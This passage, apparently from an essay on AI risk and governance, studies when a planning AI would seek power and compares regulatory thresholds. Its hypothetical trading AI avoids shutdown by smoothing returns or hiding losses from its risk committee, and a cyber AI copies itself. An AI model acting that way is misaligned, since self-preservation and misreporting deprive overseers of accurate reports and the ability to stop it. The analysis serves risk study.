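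These replies would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made an agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they hold, but admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of any kind.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the orthogonality thesis. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This seems right about animals, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because an intelligent agent's values can still be bad for others, as those of the spider *Portia* are for the spiders it hunts.

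I think the replies deal well with the point about ethics. A planner that works among people has to predict that they will resent a broken promise, but it can do so without caring whether they do. The replies do less to explain how a system built for Go would learn about electricity supplies. Häggström assumes an AI that already exceeds people in nearly every field, then treats all its abilities as instrumental.

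If open-world planning requires general intelligence, a planner good enough to escape human control would already have the wide view that Müller and Cannon describe. Both premises could then apply to the same systems, and the argument would depend on whether a wide view changes an agent's goals. If a system can plan that well without general intelligence, it may be dangerous without having a wide view. Müller and Cannon allow for this case, accepting that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious and perhaps catastrophic damage, though they don't think this would be the risk from superintelligence that the standard argument describes.

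### A planner that only trades

Suppose an investment firm builds an AI that can only trade, and tells it to make as much money as possible over 24 months. At the end of each month, a risk committee decides whether to keep it running. The AI's domain includes only the people and institutions that matter to trading.

An AI that plans trades needs to know very little about the world before it starts gaining resources. A model of prices, orders and its own account is enough, because more capital lets it make larger trades. Carlsmith gives an even simpler example. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with no money or institutions, and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. It is unclear how far they planned, but the usefulness of the blocks was enough to produce the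 behaviour.

The trading AI could also start avoiding shutdown without knowing much. It only has to learn that certain patterns in its account tend to come before the end of trading. If the committee stops it with probability q at the end of each month, then over a horizon of N months it can expect to trade for

M = (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q

months. Suppose q is 5%, but the AI can cut it to 1% by making its returns look smoother. If it earns the same amount in every month that it runs, the table gives the largest share of its monthly profit that it would sacrifice to do this.

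| Horizon in months | Expected months at 5% | Expected months at 1% | Profit worth sacrificing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 12 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 19% |
| 24 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 34% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 45.3 | 58% |

The AI has the same knowledge of the world in every row, but a longer horizon gives it a stronger reason to stay in operation.

How an AI trading system responds to the committee overseeing it depends on how much its model covers and which actions it can take. If its model covers only prices and orders, it can make its returns smoother by taking fewer risks, which the committee would probably welcome. If it can also predict how the committee reads reports, and can choose when to record losses, it may hide them. This requires a model of only a few people in one role, but the damage could still be large. In 1995, the trader Nick Leeson brought down the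 British bank Barings after hiding losses of about £800 million in an account meant for errors.

Resisting people who have found out is much harder. The committee might call in auditors, the police might seize the firm's computers, or an employee might pull out a plug. The AI would then face the relevance problem in full, and one that knew only about trading would probably fail as soon as people responded in a way its model left out. It could therefore do great harm but not keep control for long, which falls well short of the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument.

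Which subjects a planner knows about may matter more than how many. An AI confined to cyber operations would be more worrying than the trading AI, even if it knew no more subjects, because its domain includes servers, passwords, backups and the administrators who can switch machines off. Copying itself or taking over more computing power would be an ordinary step in its work, whereas the trading AI would have to learn about a new field first.

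Even a planner with a broad model of the world may not seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. It might understand that more computing power or fewer human controls would help, yet never consider plans to get them because its training had discouraged such plans. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but hard to arrange, since the AI would have to keep overlooking useful options it could see.

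### Generality and autonomy in current rules

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on the developers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines by their significant generality and the wide range of tasks they can perform. The trading AI wouldn't count, however far ahead it planned. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, including some safety functions in electricity supply, can also cover narrow systems, but they depend on what people use a system for rather than how well it plans.

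Autonomy is more prominent in AI companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. At the highest, the model "can operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time" and can gain resources while people actively try to stop it. It must also have broad abilities, outperforming leading experts on diverse, open-ended projects. The framework has separate tiers for cyberattacks, and a model can reach the highest of these by carrying out new kinds of attack "given only a high-level desired goal". An AI capable only of cyber operations could therefore be in the top tier for cyberattacks and well below it for loss of control.

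The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". They must also be plausibly able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A fairly narrow system might meet these conditions if people relied on it heavily and gave it that access.

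Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers both specific abilities and generality. The April version tracks whether a model's "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough situational awareness and stealth that it might significantly undermine human control, but the framework applies only to models that "display significant generality". OpenAI's framework also bases its scope partly on the EU's general-purpose category.

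Rules that apply only to sufficiently general AI systems work well if long-horizon planning in the real world requires general intelligence, because they will then cover any planner capable of serious harm in the open world. Otherwise, a dangerous specialist system could fall outside them. This gap probably matters little at present, since the most capable planners are all general-purpose models, but that could change if someone trained a small specialist on records of a large model's cyber operations.

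The wording of a threshold can also leave it unclear whether a model needs broad abilities to cross it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, has a threshold for AI self-improvement that refers to a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing this from the narrow superhuman performance that AI already has. Without one, two evaluators could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.
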